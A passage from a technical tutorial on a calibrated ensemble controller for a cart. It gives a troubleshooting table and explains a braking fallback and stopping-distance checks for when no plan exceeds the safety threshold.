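| Far more than 5% of runs miss the corrected bound | Conditions or the controller changed after calibration | Compare old and new differences, then recalibrate |
| Overall coverage is right but failures cluster | One situation has much larger errors | Calculate coverage for each situation |
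| No plan passes the threshold | The search is too small, one member is faulty or C is too large | Search longer, inspect the lowest-scoring member and compare C with the highest possible score |
| One predicate causes most failures | Poor scaling or a badly predicted variable | Plot that variable's predicted and real values |
| The sampled run satisfies the formula but the machine crosses a limit | The violation happened between samples | Record the run at a higher rate |
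| The controller works in simulation but reacts late on the machine | The simulation ignores computing time | Log decision times and add the delay to the simulation |

### When no plan has enough margin

The controller must have a safe fallback for when no candidate scores above C. It can first use any remaining time to search longer. If that also fails, it switches to the fallback, which for the cart is braking. It should not lower C to make a plan pass, because the guarantee would then no longer apply.

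The fallback should depend as little as possible on the ensemble, so that it does not repeat the planner's mistakes. For the cart, the engineer can measure stopping distances at several speeds and loads and use the longest at each speed, plus an allowance for measurement error. Before applying a push, the controller checks that the cart could still stop before the limit after it. Suppose the longest measured stopping distance is 0.7 metres at the speed the cart could reach after the push. If the push could take the cart to 5.1 metres, the cart would stop by 5.8 metres and the push is acceptable. If it could take the cart to 5.4 metres, the cart could overrun the limit, so the controller has to brake earlier.

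This check applies to every action, including those from plans with a high predicted score. Otherwise, the controller may switch to the fallback too late to stop. To avoid switching back and forth, it should resume planning only when a new plan exceeds C by a set amount.

If braking leaves the cart short of 4 metres, the run violates the formula. The test report should count this as a failure but list it separately from an overrun, because stopping short may cause only a delay, while an overrun may damage the machine.
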